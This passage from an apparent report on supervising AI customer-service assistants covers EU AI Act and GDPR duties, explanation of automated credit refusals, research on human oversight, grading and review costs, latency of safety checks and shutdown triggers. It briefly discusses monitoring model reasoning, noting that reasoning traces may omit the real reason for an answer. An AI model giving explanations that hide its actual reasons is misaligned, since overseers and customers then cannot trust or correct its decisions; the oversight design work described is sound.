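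Sinch also has a commercial interest in the survey's results, because it sells communications infrastructure and its chief product officer argues that such infrastructure should provide the safety systems engineers now spend too much time building. A "rollback" could be anything from restoring last week's version to closing a service for good. Since 98% of those polled were increasing their investment in AI, most of these companies, like Klarna, seem to have changed how they use it without giving it up.

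## European law: what oversight and explanation are required

An assistant at a lender such as Klarna could tell one customer when a refund will arrive and help decide whether another may pay in instalments. European law treats these two tasks very differently. The main law is the AI Act, which the EU began applying in stages in February 2025 and amended in July 2026. Most of its duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, also applies.

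The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A shop that rents a finished assistant is normally a deployer, while a shop that has one built and runs it under its own name is both. The Act, as amended, also covers providers outside the EU that offer their systems there (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

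### Which assistants count as high-risk

An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses. One entry, which DLA Piper (2026) quotes, covers systems intended to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score". Another covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Neither entry covers an assistant that answers delivery questions or one that quotes prices for car insurance.

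An assistant that uses a customer's payment history to decide whether to offer a payment plan is probably judging that customer's credit, but one that sets up the same three instalments for everyone is not. There is an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because, as Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes, they do not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. The exception never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, so it is unlikely to apply to an assistant that rates customers. The European Commission published draft guidelines on these boundaries in May 2026 and took comments until late July, so the treatment of some borderline cases may still change.

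A manager can also turn an ordinary assistant into a high-risk one by putting it to a new use. Under Article 25, a shop that takes a supplier's delivery assistant and lets it decide on payment plans becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, then requires the original supplier to help the shop by providing documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. The supplier does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A manager should check the contract for such a clause before extending what the assistant does.

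### Duties for a delivery assistant

Article 50 requires providers to design an assistant so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Cursor's support email of April 2025, signed "Sam", predates the rule, but a similar email to an EU customer today would probably break it, because a first name doesn't indicate that the sender is AI.

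The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the article. They are not binding, although Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* expects them to influence how national authorities enforce it. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons welcomed the draft version but thought it of limited practical value to non-specialists, partly because of how it assesses whether it is obvious that a customer is dealing with AI. A short notice at the top of every chat avoids that question. Providers must also mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, and those whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to do so.

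Article 4 concerns AI literacy, the knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. The original version required companies to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures that support its development, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU's stated reason was the burden on companies, particularly small ones. The change matters for overseers, although Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the difference in wording as slight. A company may well comply even if its managers still can't tell an outdated document from an invented answer after a half-day course.

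The measures must still take account of what staff already know and where they use the system. For a service manager, this suggests practice with real material, such as tracing a wrong answer through a decision record, rather than a lecture on how language models work.

The Act does not require a delivery assistant to have a human overseer or to explain its answers, though the company may still be liable for wrong advice.

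### Duties for a credit assistant

Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
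- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A manager can do all of this without reading code, given the right material. To understand a credit assistant's limits, they need error rates for different kinds of applicant. To interpret a refusal, they need to see which facts about the customer went into it. A stop button is of little use unless somebody has planned for enough human agents to take over the applications.

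Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in it. This is much stricter than the literacy duty, because a course doesn't satisfy it if the person trained still can't do the work. Authority is easy to overlook. A service manager lacks it if they can see that a refusal is wrong but have to ask the credit department to change it, and the department usually says no.

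The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and tell customers that the company is using it in decisions about them. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Deleting records after thirty days might suit a delivery assistant but would usually be too early here. But under the GDPR, a company may keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Customers can also ask for a copy of their data, including what a decision record contains about them, so whoever designs the record should assume that the customer may read it.

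Testing for discrimination can involve data on ethnicity, religion or health, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data. The European Union now lets companies use such data to find and correct bias, but only when no alternative, such as synthetic data, would work. Companies should therefore start with tests that use invented customers, such as the pairs of names in the section on graders.

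Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a customer who faces a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the customer must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human agent made the final choice, but only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right.

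### Dates after the 2026 delay

The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses like credit scoring by sixteen months, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late.

| Duty | Delivery assistant | Credit assistant | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | Yes | Yes | 2 February 2025, in its present form since 27 July 2026 |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Yes | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
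| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | No | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Competent overseers with authority (Article 26) | No | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Explain the decision on request (Article 86) | No | Yes | 2 August 2026, but see below |

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated text, in which the delay covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk is postponed. A customer who relied on Article 86 today would probably face the objection that no credit assistant is legally high-risk yet, so the right seems unlikely to have much effect before December 2027.

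The Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date (systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030). A bank could launch a credit assistant in November 2027, leave the design alone, and stay outside Articles 14 and 26. It is unclear whether switching to a new language model counts as a significant change, but it plausibly does. If so, few assistants would keep the exemption for long, because providers replace their models often.

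### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The GDPR already gives customers the right to an explanation of a fully automated decision, so they don't have to wait for the AI Act. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good.

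An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, concluded that the company had done enough, even though the company had told CK nothing more. CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information. The judges then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

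The Court held that customers have a genuine right to an explanation, but not in the form of the expert's list. The company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different might be enough. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score it had sent her.

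The words "actually applied" in effect make a faithful explanation a legal requirement. The "equal weight" explanation could not account for the refusal, although it may have sounded reasonable. CK could tell that something was wrong only because the score contradicted the outcome, and the same explanation would have looked plausible if the score had been lower.

A company cannot refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. A company that rents its scoring system should therefore make sure its contract lets it obtain this information from the supplier.

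The ruling covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A decision can still be covered when a human agent is involved. In an earlier case, decided in 2023 and concerning the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. These rules could change, because proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* was published.

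### Explaining a refused payment plan

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant to spread the price of a €900 washing machine over twelve months. The assistant passes her details to a scoring program, which calculates:

score = (monthly income − monthly loan payments) ÷ 10 − 12 × late payments in the past year.

The shop approves customers who score at least 137. One customer earns €1,900, pays €410 a month on other loans and has paid late twice, so she scores 149 − 24, or 125. The assistant refuses her, and no human agent is involved.

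"You do not currently meet our criteria" would not satisfy the Court, because it names none of her data. Sending her the formula alone might not satisfy it either, though this one is simple enough that some customers would follow it. A better explanation says that an automated check produced the refusal, and gives her these facts:

| What the check used | Her figure | Enough for approval, if nothing else changed |
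|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,900 | €2,020 or more |
| Monthly payments on other loans | €410 | €290 or less |
| Late payments in the past year | 2 | 1 or none |

It should also tell her that the GDPR gives her the right to explain her side, contest the decision and ask for a human agent to review it. She can use the table to contest the decision if, for example, one of the late payments was her bank's mistake. Correcting it would raise her score to 137, and she would get the plan. The table doesn't show whether it is reasonable to count a late payment so heavily, and she may want to argue about that too.

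The figures in the right-hand column have to come from running the scoring program with one fact changed at a time, not from the language model's explanation of the refusal. An engineer can set up software to check every number in the message against the program's output before the customer sees it.

The shop would find the decision harder to explain if the language model had made it. An engineer could rerun the request with different incomes, but if the model approved it in seven runs out of ten at €2,020 and in six out of ten at €2,100, there would be no threshold to report. The shop would have to say that the outcome depended partly on chance, which it could hardly defend as a principle. Companies are therefore better off basing the decision on a fixed rule and using the model only to collect the facts and explain the result.

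### Whether people can do what the law asks

Critics doubt that human oversight works even when a company follows the rules. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies, most of which assumed that a person could catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green argued that research contradicts this assumption, because people defer to wrong advice, struggle to judge how good an algorithm is, and often override it in the wrong cases. He also argued that oversight rules do harm by making faulty systems look safe and shifting the blame to the person overseeing them.

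He was writing about governments, but the objection fits Article 14 well, because overseers can be aware of automation bias and still be subject to it. The earlier experiments with quiz answers and with researchers' editing mostly support him.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Because the participants came from the relevant professions, the result is harder to dismiss than one from a quiz.

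The reply is that such overseers lack something they need. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight can be effective when the overseer has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions and suitable intentions. Someone with 300 refusals to review in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each, and tiredness alone would undermine their control over their own actions. On this view, the experiments show only that badly equipped people fail.

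*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff in a US county who used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and the family's records to draw on.

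The lending professionals had a harder task in one respect, because discrimination usually appears only across many cases, while a wrong risk score can clash with the facts of a single case. An overseer who reads refusals one at a time could find each one defensible and still miss that women are refused more often than men with the same income. Better information about each applicant wouldn't help much. The overseer would need refusal rates for different groups, or the paired tests.

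It also matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. This is encouraging for a service manager checking answers against a refund policy they know by heart, but less so for credit decisions, where a statistical score may well predict repayment better than a manager can. A human agent who reviews refused payment plans is probably most useful for finding wrong data and hearing the customer's side, and may do harm by second-guessing the prediction.

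Green proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that an organisation would have to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it. The AI Act does not go that far. It requires a system that people can oversee effectively and overseers who are competent, but no article expressly requires a company to measure how many errors those overseers catch. A company can still measure this by planting errors, as it would to test a grader. It could mix 40 refusals it knows are wrong into 400 ordinary ones and count how many of the 40 the overseer reverses. If the overseer reverses 30, the true catch rate is probably between 60% and 86%. Repeating the test with twice as much time per case, or with the customer's data beside the score, would show whether the conditions that Sterz and colleagues describe make a difference in that department.

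## The price of oversight: 100,000 conversations a month

Planting errors and giving reviewers more time per case both take staff time, as does nearly every other method described so far. An invented service shows how much. Its assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, and the calculations rest on these assumptions:

- Two per cent of the conversations, or 2,000, contain a fault, serious or minor.
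- Reading a transcript takes four minutes, and the reader notices any fault in it.
- An hour of staff time costs $30.
- For each conversation, a grader reads 4,500 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) and writes 300.
- The provider charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

Only the token prices come from a published source. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* gives them for that model, and the discounts on Anthropic's price page imply the same $2 for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. A company should replace the other figures with its own. Four minutes per review may be too low, since the reviewers in Singh and colleagues' study typically spent 24 to 36 minutes on each voice call. At 24 minutes, all the staff costs below would be six times as high.

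Grading every conversation costs

100,000 × (4,500 × $2 + 300 × $10) ÷ 1,000,000 = $1,200.

The bill could be lower, because Anthropic has offered a 50% discount on work that doesn't need an immediate answer, such as grading finished conversations. But The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* gives prices of $3 and $15, which would raise the bill to $1,800, and reports that the model uses far more tokens than its predecessor. At the original prices, a grader that wrote 3,000 tokens per conversation instead of 300 would cost $3,900.

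Staff time costs much more:

| What staff read | Transcripts | Hours | Staff cost | Faults found, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100,000 | 6,667 | $200,000 | 2,000 |
| A random sample | 300 | 20 | $600 | About 6 |
| All flags | 6,500 | 433 | $13,000 | 1,600 |
| Flags from a stricter grader | 2,180 | 145 | $4,360 | 1,200 |

Reading all 100,000 conversations would take about 48 people, each working 140 hours a month. Reading the 6,500 flags from the example in the section on graders costs more than ten times as much as producing them, so a supplier that quotes only the price of grading leaves out most of the cost.

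### What a clean sample proves

The random sample finds very few faults, but it gives the manager an estimate that doesn't depend on the grader. Software should draw the sample from all conversations, including those that customers abandoned. A manager who picks transcripts by hand will probably choose too many long or angry ones.

Suppose the manager reads 300 random transcripts and finds no serious fault. By the formula given earlier for repeated tests, the manager can say with 95% confidence that the rate of serious faults is below about 1%. The rule of three gives the same answer without a calculator:

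highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean transcripts.

It works well for samples of more than about thirty.

A rate of 1% allows up to 1,000 serious faults a month. A sample of 300 would miss a fault that affects 200 customers a month 55% of the time. To bring the limit down to 100 faults, the manager would need 3,000 clean transcripts, which take 200 hours to read. The manager can also combine clean samples from different months. Three monthly samples of 300 bring the limit down to 0.33%, provided the assistant and its customers' questions haven't changed much.

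The upper limit on the rate of serious faults also depends on how reliably the manager notices them. A manager who notices three quarters of them and finds none in a sample of 300 conversations can conclude only that the rate is below about 1.3%. Even if the manager notices every serious fault, finding one in the sample raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Sampling the riskiest conversations separately is often a better use of reviewers' time. If 5,000 of the conversations involve refunds and a reviewer finds no serious faults in a sample of 300 of them, that group probably has no more than about 50 serious faults a month. This sample can't be used to estimate faults in the other 95,000 conversations.

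### How many flags to read

Many graders can score each conversation, and the company decides how high the score must be to raise a flag. Suppose a higher threshold catches 60% of faults instead of 80%, and wrongly flags 1% of sound conversations instead of 5%. The grader then raises 1,200 correct flags and 980 false ones. Reading the 2,180 flagged conversations takes 145 hours, down from 433 at the lower threshold, but missed faults double from 400 to 800.

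The looser threshold costs another $8,640 in staff time and finds another 400 faults, or $21.60 for each extra fault. It is worth using if the average extra fault would otherwise cost the company or the customer more than that. A wrongly refused $60 refund probably would cost more and an overlong reply would cost less, so the company can use the looser threshold for refunds and cancellations and the stricter one for everything else.

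### Checks that keep the customer waiting

Reading transcripts afterwards doesn't slow the assistant down. Checking a reply before the customer sees it does, because the check can't start until the reply is complete. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) breaks the wait down as

check on the question + model's reply + check on the reply,

plus the time it takes to send text between systems. It cites measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different checking models. Meincke and Terwiesch (2025), in *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs*, add that a company can chain several checks together, but each has to wait for the previous one to finish.

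Holding a reply back also keeps the customer from reading it while the model is still writing. In tests reported in *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), the first text appeared after a median of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds when the software showed replies as the model wrote them, and 1.29 to 3.09 seconds when it waited for the whole reply.

A check that explains its verdict takes much longer than one that doesn't. The check in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) answers only "allow" or "block" and takes a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds, excluding network time. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares two checks on an assistant that spent 3.75 seconds on each step of its tasks. A verdict alone added 0.15 seconds per step, while a verdict with a written reason added 1.57. The tasks averaged 5.5 steps, so the check that gave reasons added almost nine seconds to a 21-second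 task, and the other added less than one. Asking the assistant to revise its plan after an objection takes even longer, and raised the average time per step from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026).

Customers may not mind every delay. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), most participants said they would use the fastest system again and rejected the slowest. But in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants did writing and advice tasks with an AI that started replying after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Those who waited only 2 seconds rated its replies as less thoughtful and less useful than the others did, apparently because people took a delay as a sign of careful thought.

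Making answers seem well considered is a poor reason to slow an assistant down. A customer asking where a parcel is will probably be impatient, and the delay could do harm by making a wrong answer more convincing. The hypothetical service could check ordinary replies without giving an explanation, and include an explanation with the checks it makes before refunds and cancellations. It could also have a human agent approve each refund before the assistant issues it. At two minutes each, approving 5,000 refunds would take about 167 hours a month.

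### Approved documents and longer reasoning

Restricting an assistant to approved documents makes its answers easier to check but leaves some customers without an answer. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services using only the government's published guidance. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the assistant answers 88% of the questions within its scope, that 90% of its answers are accurate, and that an answer takes 10.7 seconds on average. Satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers. Showing the text as the model writes it also tested well, but would require the team to redesign some safety checks.

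If the invented service left 12% of its customers unanswered and each then needed seven minutes with a human agent, the agents would spend 1,400 hours a month on them, at a cost of $42,000. This is more than three times the cost of reading the 6,500 flags. The restriction could still be worth the money, because a less restricted assistant would give some of those customers a wrong answer. The GOV.UK team reduces the number of unanswered customers by having the assistant ask them to clarify ambiguous questions and give partial answers when the guidance covers only part of a question.

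Approved material also adds to the computing bill. *GROUND* (2026) tested an assistant that answers questions about company data using approved definitions of business terms. Sending all the definitions with every question raised the response time by about 30% and the number of tokens fivefold. The cost can rise less than the token count, because providers discount text that repeats across requests. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges $0.10 per million repeated tokens once they are stored.

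Longer reasoning can make answers more accurate. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* reports tests of an assistant that the company T-Tech built to answer questions about its referral programme. A grader flagged 15.3% of the assistant's answers for unsupported claims or broken rules when the assistant wrote no reasoning, and 8.6% when it could write up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning. Removing the limit lowered the share only slightly further, to 8.4%.

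How much reasoning delays a reply depends on the model. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test of financial searches, turning on reasoning raised an OpenAI model's response time from 9.9 to 31.2 seconds, but raised the Claude and Google models' response times by only about a fifth. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) found that the best accuracy in simulated medical consultations required about four seconds of reasoning after each message. Reasoning gives the overseer a longer trace to read, but the trace may still leave out the real reason for the answer.

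### A script against a language model

T-Tech's customers had previously used a scripted bot, which followed 20 scenarios that staff had written in advance. A manager could read every path through such a bot. For eight days the company randomly assigned customers to the script or to the new assistant, with about 17,600 conversations in each group:

| | Scripted bot | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
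| Closed without a human agent | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer returned within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Expert reviewers found an error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Staff time per conversation | 110 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Average satisfaction score | 4.45 | 4.38 |

Only the small drop in satisfaction could easily be due to chance. Over 100,000 conversations, the difference in staff time would be about 1,040 hours, or $31,200 at the invented service's wage.

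The script also made more errors. Most of the difference came from actions unrelated to what the customer needed, which reviewers found in 17.1% of the script's conversations and 1.5% of the new assistant's. A manager could have read all 20 scenarios and found nothing wrong with any of them. To learn that customers were ending up in the wrong scenario, the manager would have had to read the transcripts.

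The comparison may make language models look better than they are, because T-Tech's own staff ran it and the new assistant also had better documents and an extra lookup tool. The assistant can only look things up, so the results are little evidence of how well assistants that pay refunds would work. Reviewers later found errors in 12.1% of 13,615 consultations, although the mix of requests may have changed by then. A company can also script only the riskiest steps, as Nubank did with card replacements, and leave the rest of the conversation to the model.

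### Does transparency make an assistant worse?

T-Tech's script lends some support to the view that companies have to choose between a system they can inspect and one that works well. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) give a stronger example in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*. They trained a safety check to reason without writing anything down, by passing lists of numbers from one step to the next inside the model. It was as accurate as a check that writes out its reasoning, but it was 12.9 times faster and cost less to run because it used 22.4 times fewer tokens.

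Self-checking can also make an assistant less helpful. When T-Tech had GPT-5.5 draft a reply, criticize it in writing and then revise it, the share of replies that made unsupported claims or broke rules fell from 17.5% to 15.8%. But the share that addressed what the customer needed also fell, from 86.0% to 82.9%.

The opposing argument is that people can't improve an assistant without looking at what it does. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes systematically reading conversations and failures as central to finding problems and deciding what to change. The assistant's accuracy rose from 76% to 90% during the project. The team attributes part of this gain to better models, so the figures don't show how much the reading contributed.

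T-Tech's quality assessors read 674 answers and commented on what was wrong with them, for example that the assistant had confused the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. The researchers turned the recurring complaints into ten checks and used them in training. Compared with a version trained on more general rules, the share of flagged answers fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the share that addressed the customer's need rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. The new training also directly penalized answers that missed the customer's need, which may account for part of the second improvement. Reading 674 answers at four minutes each takes about 45 hours, which is a modest amount of work for improvements of that size.

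Models don't reliably become easier or harder to monitor as they grow more capable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked small models during training and found only a weak link between their ability and how well their reasoning could be monitored. In mathematics, the link was positive for one model and negative for another.

The two arguments mostly concern different drawbacks. Written reasons, self-criticism and rigid scripts affect the reply itself, so they can make it slower or less useful. Decision records and transcripts take staff time to read, but the software can save them without delaying the reply. A company can therefore use fast checks without explanations on ordinary replies and look for the causes of failures later. With a payment, investigating afterwards may be too late, so it is usually worth waiting a few seconds for a check that includes an explanation.

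### A week's work for one manager

The invented service has about 23,000 conversations a week. Even the stricter grader raises about 500 flags, which take 33 hours to read, so the manager needs a nearly full-time reviewer. The manager's own share could fit into ten hours:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Read 70 random transcripts against the written procedures, and open the sources | 4 h 40 min |
| Judge 30 flags again without seeing the reviewer's verdicts | 2 h |
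| Trace five confirmed faults through their decision records | 1 h 20 min |
| Read the results of the fixed test cases, which run automatically | 30 min |
| Compare the week's totals, split by reason for contact | 30 min |
| Agree on repairs with an engineer and whoever maintains the documents | 1 h |

The random transcripts should come first, so that the week's flags don't influence what the manager looks for. Over a month, these transcripts add up to the sample of 300. Once a month, the reviewer's batch should also include some planted faults.

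The manager and the reviewer together spend about 189 hours a month on oversight, which costs $5,660 at $30 an hour. Grading brings the total to about $6,900, or seven cents a conversation, not counting engineers' time. A company that announces savings from its assistant, as Klarna did, should subtract these costs first.

The manager should agree in advance on what will trigger a call to a specialist or a shutdown, because it is harder to set a limit while customers are complaining. The limits for the invented service might be these:

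| What the manager finds | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Five or more faults in the 70 random transcripts | An engineer investigates, and the manager reads another 70 |
| A test that passed all thirty runs last week now passes 24 or fewer | An engineer looks for a change in the model, instructions or documents |
| Replies that contradict a correct passage in their decision records | An engineer reruns the cases |
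| Different decisions for customers who differ only in name, confirmed by a second set of runs | An engineer and a lawyer investigate, and human agents take over those decisions |
| The same false rule in several replies | Human agents take over that topic until the repair passes its tests |
| A payment to the wrong account, or one customer's data shown to another | The assistant loses access to that function immediately |
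| Missing decision records | The assistant stops making payments and changes, because nobody could trace them |
| Three or more serious faults in the 70 random transcripts | The manager switches the whole assistant off |

At the usual fault rate of 2%, the sample would contain five or more faults by chance in 1.3% of weeks, or about once every year and a half. But if the rate tripled to 6%, the sample would reach five faults and trigger an investigation in only 41% of weeks. The manager therefore also needs the tests, flags and customer complaints as warnings.

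T-Tech required reviewers to find critical errors in fewer than 5% of conversations before its assistant could go live, and the reviewers found 0.7%. At the invented service's 100,000 conversations a month, a 5% rate would affect 5,000 customers, which is far too many if the errors involve money. Three serious faults in 70 transcripts suggest a rate between about 1% and 12%. Even a 1% rate would affect about 230 customers a week.

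Switching the AI off completely would send 23,000 conversations a week to human agents. At seven minutes each, that is about 2,700 hours, or the work of 77 people. Few companies have that many to spare, and a manager who knows this may wait too long to switch it off. Switching off refunds alone would add about 135 hours a week, which four people could handle. The company should build a separate switch for each kind of request, let the manager use it without asking permission, and test it during a quiet hour. For a full shutdown, it needs a list of urgent cases for human agents to answer first and a message with the expected wait for customers.

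Before switching refunds back on, the manager should have an engineer repeat the failed case and similar ones. Each mistake costs money, so 30 correct runs are too few, and 300 is more sensible. The assistant can then handle a small share of refunds while human agents handle the rest, and the reviewer reads all of its refund conversations for the first week.
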